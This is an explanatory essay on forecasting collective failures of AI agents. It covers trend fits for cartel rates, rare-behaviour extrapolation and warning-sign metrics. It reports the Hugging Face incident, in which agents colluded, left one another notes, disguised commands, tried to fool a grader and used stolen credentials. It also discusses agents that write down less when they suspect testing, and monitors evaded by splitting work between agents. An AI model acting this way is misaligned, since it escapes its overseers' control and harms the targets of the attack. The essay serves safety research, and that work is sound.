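Forecasters usually project a failure rate by fitting a curve to results from several generations of models. Odds, meaning failures divided by non-failures, are easier to project than percentages because a straight line through percentages can pass 100%. In Andon Labs' business simulations, Opus 4.8 formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs and Fable 5 in 9 of 12, so the odds rose sixfold, from 0.5 to 3. If the next model were as far ahead of Fable 5 as Fable 5 is of Opus 4.8, another sixfold rise would bring the odds to 18, or a cartel rate of about 95%.

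That forecast is very uncertain. With only 12 runs per model, sampling error alone leaves a range from about 50% to more than 99%. Extended backwards, the same line implies that the model before Opus 4.8 would form cartels about 8% of the time, but Andon Labs found in Vending-Bench Arena that earlier models fixed prices more often than Opus 4.8. Anthropic had changed the training, and using the line means attributing the effect of that change to skill.

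Two points can't show the shape of a curve either. A simple S-curve has two unknowns and the rise-and-fall curve described earlier has four, so checking the second requires at least five similarly trained models. Few developers have released that many while the tests stayed the same.

OpenAI's recent models show how quickly a trend can reverse. In one training run before the Hugging Face incident, serious unauthorised communication between agents had been rising sharply. When OpenAI later gave similar hacking tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, 43% of the sampled runs included speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% for the more capable Astra. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout its training, from the data to the grading.

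A forecaster could therefore project skill from tests in which agents are told to cause the failure, but for propensity it is more honest to give a range than a trend. In *PROVE*, released models colluded in 14% to 85% of episodes, and training brought one of them down to 1%. If any rate from 1% to 85% is possible, the forecast number of incidents varies by a factor of 85, even when every other term is known exactly.

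### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The number of deployments is easier to handle because statistical methods can project from a small test to a much larger one. A prompt that didn't produce a harmful answer when someone tried it can still have a small chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that chance for each prompt in a test, then use the riskiest prompts to project how risky the worst one would be in a larger set.

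Let *p*ₙ be the level of risk that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, among the riskiest prompts, it roughly follows

−ln *p*ₙ = *k* · *n*^(−α),

where *k* and α come from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. The left-hand side falls from 13.8 to 6.9, so it halves each time *n* grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then produce a harmful answer about 3% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 18% of the time. A developer could predict a serious problem without having seen a single harmful answer.

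Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all their settings, including smaller tests, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest ones. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

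Nobody has shown that this works for groups. In principle, each prompt could be replaced with a set of starting conditions, including the agents' tasks, permissions and channels, and the researcher would run each set many times. There are three difficulties:

- It would be expensive. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate tiny probabilities directly from the model's output, but a group's behaviour develops over many turns, so researchers have to run it repeatedly. A thousand sets of conditions with 100 runs each would take 100,000 group runs, and even that couldn't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from zero.
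- The method assumes that the test and the deployment draw on the same kinds of situation. Agents that leave messages for later agents change the situation as they go.
- It projects to more uses of the same model, not to a better model. It can help with *N* in the formula, but it can't predict whether the next generation will cross a skill threshold.

The amount of testing required might be manageable. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, and a group test could concentrate on the conditions in which agents try to contact one another. They also ran a smaller experiment that relied on repeated sampling, as a group test would have to, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

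### What surprised an investigator

Statistical methods require someone to decide what to count, and even specialists misunderstood the Hugging Face attack at first. Cotra, who has worked on AI takeover scenarios for years, wrote in August 2026 that she had started her investigation with a mistaken picture of it. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She had also thought that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tests.

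Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes how the investigation proved her wrong on each point. She also hadn't expected agents to sacrifice their own runs for the group or to disguise the commands they ran. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, at least 96 of the transcripts showed a command that the agent hadn't run. Most of these surprises concern motives, channels and willingness to cooperate, not how well any single agent could hack.

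Cotra now expects that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, in which copies of agents keep running on a company's computers without its knowledge. She thinks such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, and might eventually control the company's AI development. She described the incident as "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is a judgement about how far behaviour has moved towards takeover, not a probability, and she didn't predict a takeover within six months.

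Her six-month forecast runs to late February 2027. It is about what agents can do, so a lack of incidents by then wouldn't refute it. A fairer test would be to build an isolated copy of a company's systems, tell agents to set up a hidden deployment there, and see whether it survives for a week while the security team looks for it.

In the interview, Cotra also argued that the agents might have behaved much worse without being any more skilled. She thinks they paid little attention to people because of what they happened to have read. They tried to fool an automated grader because a research paper described one. If the paper had described human reviewers, she thinks they would probably have made a similar effort to fool people. Reading staff messages and keeping quiet would not obviously have been harder than what they did. If she is right, a change in what the agents read could lead to a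 more dangerous failure, even with the same model.

Others draw different lessons from the incident. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented it, and that talk of autonomy lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), which appeared before Cotra's post, also treats it as a familiar kind of failure, one that is hard to avoid in complex and closely connected systems. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that the agents did go "rogue" in the sense of going far beyond what OpenAI intended, but that they did not develop malicious goals.

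Rao's essay *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, written with AI assistance, separates three claims that people tend to merge. Rao argues that the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some degree organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented their own goal. Rao also warns that AI agents did much of the transcript analysis, so a vivid account of an agent civilisation could partly reflect how one model retells another's story.

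For forecasting purposes, Cotra and Khlaaf disagree mainly about the channel term. If good isolation can keep it close to zero, more skilled agents won't cause more incidents of this kind. But if better agents can break through isolation that stopped their predecessors, it will rise with skill. Testing several generations of agents against the same well-secured set-up would help settle this. OpenAI's July set-up can't settle it, because it was poorly secured and agents got through it with access they already had.

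In remarks quoted by Platformer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worries that AI systems coordinate better and faster than people. The speed is hard to dispute, and Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents mostly obeyed one another's vetoes and requests to hold off. But the agents still spent days trying to trick their way past a check that didn't exist. Anthropic's response was more measured. Citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

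### Warning signs before any harm

Incidents are rare, but the behaviour that leads to them can be common enough to measure. A developer would need about 235,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate had doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The developer would need only about 550 runs of each to have the same chance of detecting that the share of agents looking for partners had doubled from 4% to 8%.

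OpenAI now measures two such warning signs. The first is how often agents speculate about other agents, which fell from 43% to under 4%. Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases. The second is measured by giving an agent a web task but letting it reach only a simulated message board, where planted messages urge it to reveal private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them.

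A developer could track a warning sign for each term in the formula:

| Term | Warning sign | Known values |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Share of runs stuck on a task that no model has solved | 198 of 898 tasks in ExploitGym |
| Channel | Share of isolated agents that can read a note left by another | – |
| Propensity to make contact | Share that look for other agents unprompted | Sol 43%, Astra under 4% |
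| Propensity to obey strangers | Share that follow an unknown agent's improper instructions | Sol 52%, Astra 0% |
| Skill | Success at each step when told to carry it out | – |

Measuring how quickly staff notice planted messages would also help. At OpenAI, about ten weeks passed between the first real note and the alert that started the investigation. The early notes appeared during training, so counting them then could have given a warning before any attack.

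These signs can mislead, however. OpenAI counts speculation in agents' written reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Part of the drop from 43% could come from agents revealing less. The message board test is more convincing because it also measures what agents do. But OpenAI repeatedly revised that test to provoke bad behaviour, and if the revisions worked best on Sol, different messages might provoke Astra. Disguised commands also make any measure that relies on transcripts less reliable.

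The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Such records would help show which warning signs predict harm. Only a few incidents are well documented, so nobody can yet say how much contact between agents is too much.

### What developers and governments measure

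Most published safety tests still examine one agent at a time. In late August 2026, the only multi-agent tests Anderson found in developers' system cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of multi-agent ability in the card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic lists multi-agent orchestration among the capabilities it tested in Opus 5. Testing orchestration helps to measure how well a team of agents works, but not how often it fails to follow a rule or fixes prices.

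The Astra card, published a week after Anderson's survey, adds the two contact tests, neither of which involves a group of agents. One looks for speculation about other agents, and the other shows a single agent messages that OpenAI wrote. The tests can measure how willing an agent is to join other agents, but not what hundreds of them would build together. OpenAI notes that the tests also leave out contact between agents working for the same user in its coding software, a kind of contact it had seen internally.

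OpenAI's broadest forecast has the same limit. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each generate a new one. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's, or 53% fewer. But if OpenAI's staff used Astra ten times as much as Sol, the number of serious cases would still rise almost fivefold. Replaying one agent's last turn also can't reveal a failure that develops between agents over several days. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did, despite having fewer flags overall, and stolen credentials helped the agents attack Hugging Face.

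Agents may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra, when reasoning at maximum effort, mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short study were not substantial evidence either way.

Safety frameworks also set thresholds that commit a company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, monitoring of every run in which Astra uses tools, and alignment tests that a model has to pass before staff can use it. These measures should reduce collective failures too, but OpenAI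 adopted them because of a single model's skill. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested groups of agents for collusion but set no threshold for it.

A single-model threshold can miss a growing risk. In the first example, running ten times as many groups would raise incidents from 0.1 to 1 per month even if the company released no new model, so nothing would prompt a new assessment. A threshold also leaves out what agents can do for one another. During the Hugging Face attack, one Sol agent used a credential that others had stolen, so its own hacking skill was a poor guide to the harm it could do. Anderson also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent separately fails when an attacker splits a harmful job between agents.

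Companies could set additional triggers for a new assessment, such as a doubling of the number of agents that share storage, a new kind of permission, or a new mixture of models. This would be easiest where one company controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues, whose report for the Australian government identifies multi-agent evaluation as a gap, distinguish that case from two others: several organisations running agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and agents meeting on the open internet with nobody in charge. In a shared market, each seller can test its own agent, but only the operator might be able to test them together. On the open internet, nobody knows how many groups there are, so even the first number in the formula would be a guess.
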